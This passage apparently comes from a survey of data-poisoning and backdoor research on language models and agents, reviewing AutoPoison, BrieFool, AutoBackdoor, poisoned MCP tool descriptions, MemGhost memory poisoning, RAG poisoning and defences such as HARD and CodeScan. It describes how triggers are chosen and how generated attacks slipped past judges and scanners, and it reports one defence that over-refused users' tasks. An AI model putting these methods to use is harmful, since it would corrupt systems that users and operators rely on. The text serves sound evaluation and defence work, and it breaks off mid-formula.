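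An attacker who ignored this defence did very badly, because they computed the poison on an ordinarily trained model and it no longer fitted the defended one. Geiping and colleagues put little weight on that result, since a different learning rate or a new way of varying the images would also have spoiled the poison. A defence can therefore look strong in a test simply because it changes something the attacker had not prepared for.

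In the experiments, attackers did best when they retrained their own copy of the model with exactly the same defence and settings, then computed the poison on that copy. Running the defence inside the search for poison weakened the attack, because it made the gradients less useful. More knowledge of a defence does not guarantee a stronger attack, so a tester has to check that the defence-aware version is stronger.

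The table below gives most of their results on image classifiers. Each figure is the attack success rate averaged over 20 trials with different targets or triggers, and the attacks used knowledge of the defence where possible. The last two columns differ in which attack the defence simulated during training.

| Attack | What the victim retrains | No defence | Defence simulates the same attack | Defence simulates gradient matching |
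|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | Whole model, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | Whole model, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope (feature collision) | Whole model, fine-tuned | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs (feature collision) | Last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

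The last column is encouraging because training against one strong attack also helped against several others. The zeros are less certain than they look, since a defence that let 14% of attacks through would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 20.

The defence also reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6% and increased the running time from 8 to 40 minutes in a test against Bullseye Polytope where only the last layer was retrained. Two filters stopped the same attack with almost no loss of accuracy. However, that attack gathers many poisoned images around one target, which suits filters, and the researchers had given the filters the exact number of poisoned images. Against a small noisy patch used as a trigger, the same two filters made little difference or did worse than no defence.

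The patch experiments also suggest that optimisation does not always beat sampling. Geiping and colleagues trained some models against patches computed to be as harmful as possible, and others against random patches. The computed patches took about six hours and reduced the success of the noisy trigger only from 70% to 63%, while random noise patches took 20 minutes and reduced it to 30%. The search probably got stuck, because finding the worst patch is a hard optimisation problem. Like the pGAN experiments, these used small images, so they provide little direct evidence about language models.

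### Defence-aware attacks on a document store

Optimising poison for a retrieval store or an agent's memory involves no inner training problem, because nobody retrains the model. The attacker can add a text, read the answer and revise the text, so defence-aware attacks take much less computation.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search at Google DeepMind. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will retrieve, such as an email, without knowing what the user will ask or what private data the conversation will contain. The attacker therefore measures how often the hidden text fails across many invented conversations and searches for a version that fails less often. If the attacker can also see or estimate the model's output probabilities, they can distinguish near misses from complete failures.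 Many defences that did well on the fixed test set failed after small changes to the attack. The work is about indirect prompt injection, but poisoned documents reach a model by a similar route.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis from November, reached a different result. It tested attacks on a system that answers questions about UK building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The system runs on LightRAG, open-source software that retrieves passages of text and builds a graph of the things the documents mention and how they are related. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's value, left out the correct one and was not a refusal.

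The defence had three layers. A retrieval filter favoured passages from an approved list of documents, a graph check compared numbers with a table of official values, and an answer check withheld any answer that the cited evidence did not clearly support. The thesis by He includes one defence-aware attack for each layer and a control attack on the graph, designed without regard to the defence. All four attacks covered the same 72 questions.

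| Attack | Questions for which the attack could be built | Success, no defence | Success, all three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain control | 72 | 15.7% | 0% |
| Aimed at the retrieval filter | 71 | 12.0% | 0% |
| Aimed at the graph check | 32 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Aimed at the answer check | 71 | 8.8% | 0% |

None of the defence-aware attacks did better than the control, with or without the defence. There are several reasons to doubt that this shows the defence is robust.

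Even with no defence in place, all three attacks had lower success rates than the control. The attack on the graph check needed a related quantity that the official table left out, and for 40 of the 72 questions there was none. Those 40 counted as failures, although no attack had taken place.

With all three layers running, the retrieval filter removed every poisoned passage because none came from a document on the approved list. The filter did not check whether the content was false. Passages designed to beat the other two layers therefore never reached them.

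He's thesis tried to solve this with a second run that used only the answer check, so only one of the three attacks faced the layer it was designed against. The check refused almost every answer, letting through 5 of 213 under the control attack and 17 of 213 under the attack designed to beat it. The attack designed for the absent retrieval filter got 18 answers through, so the increase over the control is not evidence that targeting the check helped. The attack on the answer check succeeded on none of the questions where the control failed, and a statistically significant result would have required at least five such successes.

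The attack generator was also meant to revise each text until it passed the answer check, but this loop was never connected. The program logged the check's results for 355 generated texts but did not use those results to revise them. Each attack therefore made a single attempt, which is far weaker than the search that Shi and colleagues describe.

Finally, the defence had a gap that none of the attacks was designed to exploit. LightRAG writes short descriptions of the items in its graph, and these descriptions do not identify their source documents. In the thesis's check of the full model input for two poisoned questions, the false claim appeared in the descriptions every time, although the filter had removed the poisoned passages. With only the retrieval filter running, 5 of 216 answers still gave the attacker's value, and none of them cited a poisoned passage. An attacker who knew the defence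 well would probably target these descriptions.

The thesis itself says the result does not demonstrate robustness. It is still useful because it gives enough detail to show why the attacks failed and how refusing to answer can produce a good score. In the main comparison of defences, the answer check alone reduced attack success from 15.7% to 4.6%, but it refused 72% of the poisoned questions and cut accuracy on clean ones from 90% to 15%. The retrieval filter alone reduced attack success to 2.3%, refused nothing, and left about 86% of answers to poisoned questions correct.

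### Agent defences under fixed and changing attacks

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared defences for AI agents under both kinds of attack in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*. Shield, SecureClaw and ClawKeeper consist of hand-written rules. The fourth defence, HARD, uses a language model to study records of failed runs and improve the defence. One version of HARD rewrites only the agent's written security policy, and another also rewrites the rules that block dangerous actions. The researchers used half of the attack tasks to improve HARD and kept the other half for testing.

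The fixed attacks included poisoned memories and direct prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions arrive as the user's own request. Two further tests used attacks that change as they proceed. In one, the attacker revises a request after seeing the agent's response. In the other, the attacker splits a harmful goal across several requests that each look reasonable. The table gives attack success rates.

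| Defence | Memory poisoning, fixed | Direct injection, fixed | Direct injection, revised | Direct injection, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 66.3% | 36.1% | 30.9% |
| Shield | 36.5% | 36.1% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| SecureClaw | 57.3% | 66.3% | 41.0% | 27.7% |
| ClawKeeper | 53.9% | 63.9% | 30.1% | 24.1% |
| HARD, policy only | 32.7% | 16.9% | 27.7% | 4.8% |
| HARD, policy and rules | 13.9% | 12.1% | 26.5% | 12.1% |

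The full version of HARD cut the success rate of fixed direct injection by about four fifths, but cut that of revised requests by only about a quarter. Shield almost halved the success rate of fixed direct injection, but did no better than no defence when the attacker revised the requests. The full version of HARD did better than the policy alone against the fixed attacks, but worse when the attacker spread the goal over several requests. Ruan and colleagues suggest that blocking rules catch superficial patterns, which leaves the policy with fewer failures to learn general principles from.

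With no defence, the changing attacks succeeded about half as often as the fixed one. An attacker who can revise a request can also leave it unchanged, so a thorough search should have done at least as well. The search may have been too limited, or the tests may have differed in other ways. The gaps between defences are also small. If the revised attacks used the same 83 tasks as the direct injection test set, HARD's lead over ClawKeeper is three tasks. The fixed results are uncertain too, because Ruan and colleagues give different figures in their text, including 6.7% instead of 13.9% for the full version of HARD against memory poisoning.

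One of their defences was also overcautious. When they used a different language model, GPT-5.5, to improve HARD, attack success on memory poisoning fell from 63.9% to 20.3%. But the agent completed only 7.2% of its users' tasks under attack, compared with 57.8% without any defence. As with the building regulations, the defence would have looked good if judged by attack success rate alone.

Both changing attacks used only direct injection. The memory poisoning results come entirely from fixed attacks, so nobody knows how much HARD's success there would shrink if an attacker could revise the planted memories.

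## Language-model agents that write the poison

Sampling and optimisation are both difficult to use on text. TrojAI's evaluators drew most of their trigger phrases from lists that people had compiled, and a numerical search over words tends to produce strings that no customer would type. A language model can write the trigger and the poisoned examples, the two parts of a text attack that people used to write by hand.

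In the retailer's case, a tester would give the model an aim, such as refunds without an order number. The model might propose gifts for a colleague as the trigger, then write 200 conversations in which a customer mentions such a gift and gets a refund. Each conversation could have its own products, names and complaints, so a filter that looks for clusters of similar texts would be less likely to catch them.

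### AutoPoison and BrieFool

Researchers first automated the writing of poisoned examples. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoPoison, a pipeline that takes a harmless question from a training set and adds an instruction to it, such as to mention McDonald's in the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo answers the modified question, and the attacker stores that answer with the original question. Anyone who checks the training data sees a normal question and a fluent answer that mentions McDonald's.

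The researchers compared this with a simple hand-made attack that inserted a phrase naming the chain at a random point in an existing answer. The generated answers read more smoothly, with a perplexity of 4.86 against 7.38 (clean answers had 3.90). But the hand-made answers fitted the question more closely (0.58 against 0.51) and were more like the genuine answers (0.96 against 0.80), probably because a short insertion leaves the rest of a good answer unchanged. In a second attack, which taught the model to refuse harmless requests, the hand-made version repeated one stock refusal and scored far worse on all three automatic measures.

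Shu and colleagues also found that, with poison in 1% to 10% of the examples, models trained on generated answers named McDonald's more often than models trained on hand-made ones. However, the attack had no trigger, so the poisoned models brought up McDonald's when people asked about dinner parties, cologne or Swedish companies, and anybody who used them for a while would have noticed.

*Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BrieFool, an attack whose trigger is a condition the user places on the answer, such as a limit on its length, rather than a fixed phrase. People can ask for a short answer in many ways, and the attack has to work for all of them. BrieFool therefore uses a language model to generate 200 ways to state the condition, then selects a set that differ from one another as much as possible. A second model, which the researchers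 altered to ignore its safety training, writes harmful answers. BrieFool then scores these answers and keeps the ones that best fit their instructions.

With poison equal to 10% of the training data, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 94.3% of harmful requests with a length limit. At 5% poison, it complied with fewer than 4% of harmful requests without one. Common defences hardly helped. ONION, which looks for words that make a sentence less fluent, left the attack success rate at 93.1%. Translating each message into Chinese and back left it at 88.0%, since a request for a short answer survives translation. Further fine-tuning on 20 clean examples worked best but still left the rate at 76.8%.

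Two older attacks with fixed triggers lost much more of their effect under the same defences. That comparison probably overstates BrieFool's advantage, because the researchers tested every attack with varied instructions, which suited only BrieFool. The result still matters for testing, because TrojAI had left out triggers that affect a whole text. A language model made such triggers easy to produce, although a person still had to choose the condition.

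### How AutoBackdoor builds an attack

In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (November 2025) used a language-model agent to carry out the whole chain. A person fills in a template with a topic, a trigger type and a target (the content the backdoor should produce). The agent then goes through four stages.

The agent first proposes a trigger phrase that fits naturally with the topic and does not reveal the target. In the main test, the phrase was "fast food" and the target was McDonald's. The agent then writes small batches of questions that contain the phrase and answers that name the target.

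In the review stage, the same model or another one checks each pair. The trigger must fit naturally in the question, and the answer must name the target while still answering it. The reviewer accepts the pair, sends it back for rewriting or discards it, and a pair can go through at most three rounds. The agent then mixes the accepted pairs with clean data, chooses training settings such as the learning rate, and fine-tunes the model.

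The review covers only the text, not the trained model, so the agent would not write better examples if training failed to implant the backdoor. A tester who used AutoBackdoor to compare defences would have to add an acceptance rule like TrojAI's.

An average AutoBackdoor attack with 100 poisoned examples and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took about 21 minutes, with 4 spent on the trigger, 12 on writing and review, and the rest on fine-tuning. Calls to GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, cost about 2 US cents per attack, and Li and colleagues put the 0.12 hours on an A100 graphics card at about another 30 cents. At those rates, 300 attacks would cost less than $100 and use about 36 hours of graphics-card time, though running them one after another would take four or five days. Each attack needs far less computing than one of TrojAI's image classifiers, mostly because AutoBackdoor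 fine-tunes an existing model instead of training a new one. A sampling generator could also use fine-tuning.

The researchers compared AutoBackdoor with four hand-made attacks. Two were versions of BadNets, which inserts a made-up word into the question at either a random or a fixed position. The other two were VPI, which opens the question with an unrelated phrase, and MTBA, which uses several different triggers. The two main tasks for each attack were to make the model recommend McDonald's and to make it claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company.

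AutoBackdoor was about as effective as the hand-made attacks. With 200 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones, it made the Llama model recommend McDonald's in 96.3% of tests, compared with 94.7% to 98.7% for the hand-made attacks. On the false claim, with a Qwen model, it succeeded in 63.1% of tests, the lowest rate of the five attacks. The case for using it must therefore depend on how hard its attacks are to notice or remove.

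### What the GPT-4 judge could see

One defence in the experiments asked GPT-4 whether a prompt contained a trigger. For the recommendation task, GPT-4 flagged nearly 100% of the BadNets prompts and 40–70% of those from VPI and MTBA, but only 5–8% of those from AutoBackdoor.

The gap is large, and the examples that Li and colleagues print make it easy to understand. A typical generated prompt asks for popular fast food options for a quick meal, which is an ordinary question with nothing hidden in it. If the judge also flags a few per cent of clean questions by mistake, its 5–8% may be no better than chance. GPT-4 is an old model by now, and a newer judge would probably catch more of the odd phrases in the hand-made attacks. It would still have no reason to object to a question about lunch. (AutoBackdoor's reviewer also rejects prompts that sound unnatural, so the attack has already passed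 a similar test, an overlap that the next section takes up.)

A defender who looked at the answers would have a better chance of detecting the poison. In the recommendation task, 200 of about 1,200 training examples named the same restaurant chain, and a simple count of brand names would probably have exposed the attack. The judge's failure is evidence only against checking prompts one at a time.

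Choosing a natural phrase also makes testers more likely to trigger the attacker's planted behaviour. Anyone who tests a model on restaurant advice will ask about fast food and see the behaviour, which can escape notice only because it resembles a normal recommendation. The retailer's contractor would face the same problem, since a model that gave free refunds to everyone who mentioned a delivery would soon attract attention.

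### Repairing the poisoned models

Li and colleagues also applied four repair methods to the poisoned Llama models. The first fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples, and the second prunes half of its weights. The third, CleanGen, replaces suspicious-looking words while the model is answering. The fourth, CROW, trains the model to keep its internal state consistent from one layer to the next, on the theory that a trigger causes a sudden jump. The table gives the attack success rates after each repair. The hand-made columns show the lowest and highest rates among the four hand-made attacks.

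| Repair method | Recommendation, AutoBackdoor | Recommendation, hand-made | False claim, AutoBackdoor | False claim, hand-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 94.7–98.7% | 98.3% | 98.2–100% |
| Fine-tuning | 73.5% | 70.5–78.7% | 68.8% | 74.1–79.0% |
| Pruning | 71.4% | 65.7–74.8% | 78.5% | 73.1–89.2% |
| CleanGen | 75.5% | 67.4–73.5% | 90.2% | 70.6–96.1% |
| CROW | 89.8% | 72.3–85.6% | 93.1% | 64.3–84.3% |

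The researchers conclude that their generated backdoors are harder to remove than hand-made ones. Their figures support this only for the CROW defence, against which AutoBackdoor kept the highest success rate in both tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning worked about as well against AutoBackdoor as against the hand-made attacks in the recommendation task, and better against it than against any of them in the false-claim task. After pruning, AutoBackdoor's success rate ranked in the middle in both tasks. CleanGen did slightly worse against AutoBackdoor than against the other attacks in one task, but in the other it did worst against a version of BadNets.

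Each rate comes from about 50 test prompts, so the four points that separate AutoBackdoor from the closest hand-made attack under CROW amount to two prompts. The lead of nearly nine points in the false-claim task is a little more convincing. As a plausible explanation, Li and colleagues speculate that a natural trigger followed by a natural answer may not produce the sudden jump in the model's internal state that CROW is meant to suppress.

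None of the methods came close to removing any of the five attacks, but the recommendation figures understate how much the repairs helped. In a separate test, a clean Llama model named McDonald's in 33% of its answers to questions about fast food, so a perfect repair would leave a rate of about 33%, not zero. Fine-tuning cut AutoBackdoor's rate from 96% to 73%, more than a third of the possible reduction. The false-claim task avoids this problem because a clean model is unlikely to describe a burger chain as an AI company.

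### A backdoor in peer review

In the most ambitious and least successful test, Li and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor in a model that reviews scientific papers, using 2,247 papers and reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The backdoor was meant to make the model recommend a strong accept, regardless of quality, whenever a paper contained a certain sentence praising the paper.

When the model learned to review from a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, the attack success rate stayed below 23%. The attack worked better on a model that had first learned to review from clean examples.

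| Poisoned share of the second training stage | Attack success rate | After further clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 30% | 21% | 0% |
| 40% | 32% | 0% |
| 50% | 56% | 0% |

An attacker who controls half of the training data has far more power than the retailer's contractor, and even then the backdoor failed in 44% of cases. The researchers suspect that a trigger loses its influence in a very long text. But a paragraph-long trigger did no better than the single sentence, succeeding in at most 51% of cases, so the length of the text may not fully explain the failures.

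Fine-tuning succeeded completely here, which is surprising because it worked poorly on the other two tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the model loses the backdoor as it relearns how to review. The fine-tuning also made three passes over the clean data instead of two, and nobody tested whether three passes would have removed the other backdoors. The claim that existing defences cannot cope with generated attacks is therefore too broad, even for the attacks in this study.

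### Poisoned tools

Language models can also write poisoned tool descriptions, which requires no training run. Many agents now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced, and developers install packages of MCP tools from public collections. *Automatic Red Teaming LLM-based Agents with Model Context Protocol Tools* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoMalTool, a generator that turns a harmless package into a malicious one by rewriting the tool descriptions while leaving the program code working as before.

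AutoMalTool has four parts. The first invents a task that a user might need a given tool for and writes a malicious tool description to match. The second estimates whether a security scanner would flag the description. If it seems likely to escape detection, the third part runs the task in a simulated agent, once with the original tool and once with the altered one, and compares the results. If the description fails either check, the fourth part uses the reasons given to revise it. The loop can run up to ten times but usually needed about two rounds. Each malicious tool took around 200 seconds to generate and cost about 3 cents.

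The researchers applied it to 53 tools for trading stocks, sending WhatsApp messages and managing files. In about 85% of attempts, it produced a tool that passed its own checks. On real agents such as Claude Desktop and Cursor, only 34.2% of those tools had the intended effect. The rate ranged from 6.7% for one messaging attack to 83.3% for another. A tester relying on the simulation would have thought nearly all the accepted attacks worked.

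Another result in the same work is hard to reconcile with the 34.2% figure. In a check of 30 malicious and 30 harmless tools, the simulation matched the behaviour of two real agents in 53 of 60 cases. Even if all seven mismatches were malicious tools, the simulation was right about 23 of the 30, far more than expected from a rate of 34.2%. The lower figure is safer to use because it covers more agents and models.

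Two existing scanners caught few of the malicious tools. Depending on the package and the type of attack, MCP-Scan flagged between 2.5% and 13.3% of them, and Tencent's A.I.G flagged between 7.5% and 23.4%. He, Li and colleagues give summary figures of 11.1% and 23.4%, but these match only one of the six combinations they tested, the trading tools with altered inputs. The scanners did worse on most of the others.

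*MCP-ITP* (2026) describes a similar generator for a more indirect attack. The agent reads the poisoned tool's description, which leads it to misuse other tools, but never runs the poisoned tool itself. The generator revises each description using feedback from one language model that measures success and another that tries to detect the attack. In 12 agent settings, its attacks succeeded more often than a hand-made version and were detected less often.

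### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

AutoBackdoor and AutoMalTool use language models without further training and improve the text by revising it. A tester can instead train the attacking model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a program scores each one, and training changes the model's weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, trained an attacker called MemGhost to plant false memories in personal assistants such as OpenClaw, an agent that reads its owner's email and keeps notes between sessions. MemGhost sends the victim only one email, and it cannot query the agent beforehand or see how it reacts.

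*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides a memory attack into three steps, any of which can fail. The agent must store the attacker's information, possibly summarised or reworded, then retrieve it when a relevant question comes up, and then act differently because of it. Measuring each step shows a defender where an attack fails. MINJA, for example, got its records stored in 98.2% of attempts but had a final success rate of 76.8%, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security*. For MemGhost, Zhang and colleagues also require that the agent's visible reply not reveal the change, since a user who reads about a strange new memory can delete it.

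Because MemGhost cannot train against the victim, the researchers built a stand-in, an agent of the same general design with its own mailbox and memory. The attacker wrote emails, the stand-in processed them, and a scoring program checked whether the stand-in had stored the false memory and whether its reply revealed this. The program gave partial credit because an attacker that scored zero on every early attempt would have nothing to learn from. The researchers first trained the attacker to imitate the best emails, then trained it with reinforcement learning across many configurations of the stand-in.

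Zhang and colleagues tested MemGhost on 56 cases kept out of training. It succeeded at every step in 87.5% of them against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's software and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of seven other attacks, some hand-made and some based on automated search, did as well. They also report that MemGhost worked on two other agent designs and remained effective against several defences. These results come from one preprint and assume that users do not inspect their agent's memory, which is probably true of most people but not of a careful company.

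As with pGAN, the generator takes a long time to train but then produces each new attack in a single step, which suits a tester who wants thousands of attacks. But the scoring program rewards only success, not variety, so a trained attacker may settle on just a few kinds of email that work. A high success rate can therefore prove that a weakness exists while showing little about how many others there are.

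### Scenarios that people still write

In the pipeline that Li and colleagues describe as fully automated, people made most of the decisions that distinguish one attack from another. They supplied the topic, trigger type and target, wrote the reviewer's criteria, and devised the three scenarios (recommendation, false claim and peer review). The agent varied the wording within those scenarios.

The agent's attacks showed limited variety in one test. It produced five triggers for the recommendation task, and all of them worked in more than 91% of cases. The pairs of trigger and target included fast food and McDonald's, electric cars and Tesla, sportswear and Nike, and coffee shops and Starbucks. Every pair links a kind of product or company to a famous brand. The retailer could test five hundred more pairs like these and learn little about a backdoor that grants refunds, and nothing about a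 contractor who deletes the conversations in which the assistant refuses a refund. TrojAI, by contrast, used stock phrases as triggers but randomly sampled many combinations of settings. A tester could combine the two approaches by choosing the topic, the target and the amount of poison at random and leaving only the writing to the agent.

AutoMalTool automates a little more of the planning. For each tool, it generates five tasks and identifies harm that would fit them. He, Li and colleagues used it to produce 494 cases from 53 tools. But they had fixed the two types of harm in advance, in which the agent either calls a tool with the wrong inputs or misreads its output. They left out attacks that influence which tool the agent chooses, because others had already studied them. MemGhost is likewise given the false memory to plant. Zhang and colleagues specified that memory and a later question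 to test its effect for each of the 108 cases in their benchmark.

Within such limits, a language model can still produce something that nobody asked for. AutoMalTool began to put bullets, arrows and warning signs into its descriptions, although no one had listed typographical symbols as something to vary. The tools that contained them worked in 62.3% of tests, compared with 34.2% overall. The symbols may have drawn the agent's attention to the malicious instructions, or they may just have appeared more often in attacks that were strong for other reasons, since the researchers did not test the same descriptions with and without them. A defender could immediately start stripping such symbols from tool descriptions before an agent reads them.

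## How generated attacks come to share the defender's assumptions

Suppose the retailer's security team believes that triggers are always short phrases. It builds a filter that searches the purchased conversations for repeated phrases, then writes a generator that plants repeated phrases. The filter will probably do very well, but the team won't learn whether it would catch an attacker who uses polite complaints about late parcels as the trigger.

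The team's belief is a shared assumption because it shapes both the defence and the generator that tests it. No number of attacks from that generator can prove it wrong. A defence and a generator can come to share an assumption through their parameter ranges, their criteria for what looks suspicious, their list of threats, the attacks used to build the defence, or the language models they run on.

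### The same parameter ranges

A sampling generator needs a range for every setting, and its developers naturally choose values that produce working backdoors quickly. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, describe the ranges used to create 420 of TrojAI's text models. Poison made up 1% to 10% of the training data, and the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, ran from 0.00001 to 0.00004.

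Yan and colleagues argue that an attacker can give up some training speed and attack strength to avoid detection. The attacker trains the model only once, so slow training matters little, and a backdoor that works most of the time is good enough.

To test this, the researchers poisoned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, for two tasks: recognising hate speech and judging whether a film review is positive. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They planted each backdoor at three levels of training intensity.

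| Training | Poisoned share of the data | Learning rate | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the attack success rate reaches 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the attack success rate reaches 70% |

They then ran three detectors on the models. PICCOLO and DBS try to reconstruct the trigger by adjusting a candidate step by step. The Meta Classifier reduces each layer's weights to five statistics, such as the average and the maximum, and learns from example models which values suggest a backdoor. Half of its 100 example models were poisoned, and all had settings from TrojAI's usual ranges.

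On an existing set of 140 TrojAI models, the detectors caught 69% to 81% of the poisoned ones. In 12 of 18 comparisons on the new models (two tasks, three triggers and three detectors), aggressive and conservative training both made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. On hate-speech models, the Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. The other six comparisons do not necessarily show that the detectors are robust, because PICCOLO caught almost none of the moderately trained film-review models, so its detection rate could hardly fall further.

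Aggressive training worked best against DBS and the Meta Classifier, and conservative training worked best against PICCOLO, so a tester who changed the intensity in only one direction would have missed part of the problem. Yan and colleagues examined models with the sentence trigger to find out why. After conservative training, the model had barely learned the backdoor, with a loss at the true trigger of about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A detector that found the trigger would probably have rejected it as too weak. After aggressive training, the model reacted to the exact trigger but not to similar ones, so a step-by-step search had almost no signal to guide it. Aggressive training also moved the weights much further from those of a clean model, and none of the Meta Classifier's examples looked like that.

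The evidence comes from one small model, and the attacks only made it choose a wrong label. The attacker also controlled the whole training process, as someone who publishes a poisoned model would. The retailer's contractor controls only the conversations, so they could poison a similarly low share of the data but could not set the learning rate.

A tester can remedy this by setting each range according to what an attacker has the resources to do. Someone who publishes a small model can make hundreds of passes through the data, so the tester should include them. For the contractor, the range might start at a handful of conversations. The way a generator draws from the range also matters. If it picks the poisoned share evenly between 0.1% and 10%, only 4% of its attacks will use less than 0.5%, compared with 35% if it gives each factor of ten an equal chance.

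The acceptance rule may also need to change. For example, TrojAI's 95% threshold for language models could have excluded a backdoor whose maker stopped training at 70%.

Wider ranges of attack settings spread the same number of attacks more thinly, and somebody still has to guess the attacker's budget. They also don't cover settings that nobody listed. Yan and colleagues suggest training detectors on models of varied intensity, but they did not test whether this works.

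### The same idea of what looks suspicious

Language-model generators don't restrict wording to fixed ranges, but they still apply a standard to it. AutoBackdoor's reviewer, for example, rejects unnatural wording, and the GPT-4 judge that caught few of AutoBackdoor's prompts probably applies a similar standard.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 score each attack for how innocent its text looked. The hand-made attacks scored between about 2.0 and 3.7, while AutoBackdoor scored 5.00 in all 24 combinations of model, task and amount of poison. Since its score never varied, 5.00 is probably the top of the scale, so the scores cannot show whether one set of generated attacks is stealthier than another.

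A reviewer can lower the detection rate simply by selecting examples. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 poisoned conversations, and a detector would flag 400 of them. The table shows how the detection rate depends on the reviewer's choices.

| What the reviewer rejects | Conversations left | Share the detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 40% |
| 40% of conversations, chosen without regard to what the detector flags | 600 | 40% |
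| 80% of those the detector would flag and 10% of the others | 620 | 13% |
| Exactly those the detector would flag | 600 | 0% |

The agent writes the same conversations in every row. A real attacker could also use a reviewer, so the low rate is a fair warning about that detector, but it is much weaker evidence that the attack would escape other defences. Li and colleagues' results illustrate this. The four repair methods do not assess wording, and AutoBackdoor clearly survived better than the hand-made attacks against only one of them.

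A reviewer can also hide a defence's weaknesses by discarding crude attacks. Nobody at the retailer is likely to read all 20,000 purchased conversations, so the contractor could safely use a nonsense word as the trigger. Customers would never type it by accident, which would make the backdoor harder to discover in use. AutoBackdoor's reviewer would reject this attack, and a defence developed only against the surviving attacks might miss it.

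Testers can limit the problem by keeping the rejected attacks and reporting the detection rate with and without them. They can also use a reviewer that works differently from the defence, such as a person who reads a sample of the data. A human reviewer can miss attacks too, since someone who reads twenty fluent conversations is no more likely than GPT-4 to notice that 200 others mention the same restaurant.

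### The same list of threats

Some generators start from the defender's documents. In *Policy driven agentic red teaming*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, Azmat, Pandraju and colleagues presented a pipeline from the software company Red Hat that turns a written policy into attacks on an AI agent. A program extracts each requirement from the policy, records the passage that supports it, and classifies it under four published lists of risks. The pipeline then analyses the target system, writes concrete attacks, and builds a small test environment for each one.

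For a customer-service agent, the pipeline found 27 risks in one policy document and produced 31 scenarios covering eight classes of threat. Azmat and colleagues say the pipeline also extends to memory poisoning. Its fixed rules decide whether an attack succeeded, which avoids the problem of language-model judges. It also marks a scenario as unsupported if the testing software cannot reach the point of attack or observe the result. This is better than counting an attack that never took place as a success for the defence.

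The approach suits a company with unusual rules, because general benchmarks will not cover them. But it also copies the policy's omissions. If the retailer's policy covers refunds but not discount codes, the retailer may well have no check on discount codes, and nothing in the policy will lead the generator to test them. The four lists of risks may not fill the gap, since the pipeline uses them to classify requirements it has already found.

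Defences can also start from a list of security flaws. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, built CodeScan to check models that write software for signs of poisoning. One possible attack teaches such a model to replace a safe web-page function with a similar one that lets attackers run their own scripts in a visitor's browser. The defender gives CodeScan this list and some harmless, unfinished programs in which each flaw could occur.

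CodeScan adds one candidate word or symbol at a time to these programs and has the model complete them. If the same structure keeps appearing in the completions, even with different variable names, CodeScan uses a language model to check whether it contains the listed flaw. In tests on 117 models, with four kinds of attack and three classes of flaw, CodeScan was more than 97% accurate. An earlier scanner, BAIT, looks for repeated words instead of repeated structures. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the beginning of the malicious code, it recovered that code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

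CodeScan's accuracy applies only to flaws on the defender's list. If 60% of attacks used a listed flaw, and CodeScan caught 97% of those and none of the others, it would catch 58% of all attacks. Yan, Arora and colleagues say they do not aim to find uncommon or previously unknown flaws. They argue that defenders have to concentrate on a few serious flaws, and that attackers commonly choose well-established ones. The first argument is reasonable. For the second, they cite three papers in which researchers designed their own attacks, but researchers' choices may be weak evidence of what criminals would choose.

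One remedy is to have a separate attack team write its own list without seeing the policy or the defence. The team could start from what an attacker might gain. At the retailer, that might be gift cards, customers' addresses, or, for a supplier, bad reviews of a competitor's products.

However, a team that knows nothing about the defence cannot build defence-aware attacks. The retailer would need one group to write the list and another that fully knows the defence to attack it. Both groups would cost money and would probably have read the same research papers as the defenders.

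### The same attacks for building and testing

Some defences learn from example attacks, and the easiest source of these is often the generator that will later test the defence. The Meta Classifier and TrojAI's detectors both often performed poorly on poisoned models made with a different method from those in their training examples.

Defensive poisoning carries the same risk because the defender plants backdoors on purpose. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses it to protect language models whose training data might already contain poison. The defender picks four triggers, "mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt", and pairs each with a string of random words. Each pairing replaces 1% of the training examples. Kim and Lee theorise that the model will store the attacker's backdoor and the defender's in a similar way, so that removing the known ones also removes the unknown one.

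The removal stage needs only 128 clean examples. Let *x* be a clean question, *y* its proper answer, *x*′ the same question with a defensive trigger, and *y*′ the random words. Training then minimises the average of

CE(*x*, *y*) − λ log σ(*p*(*y* | *x*′) / *p*(*y*′ | *x*′))

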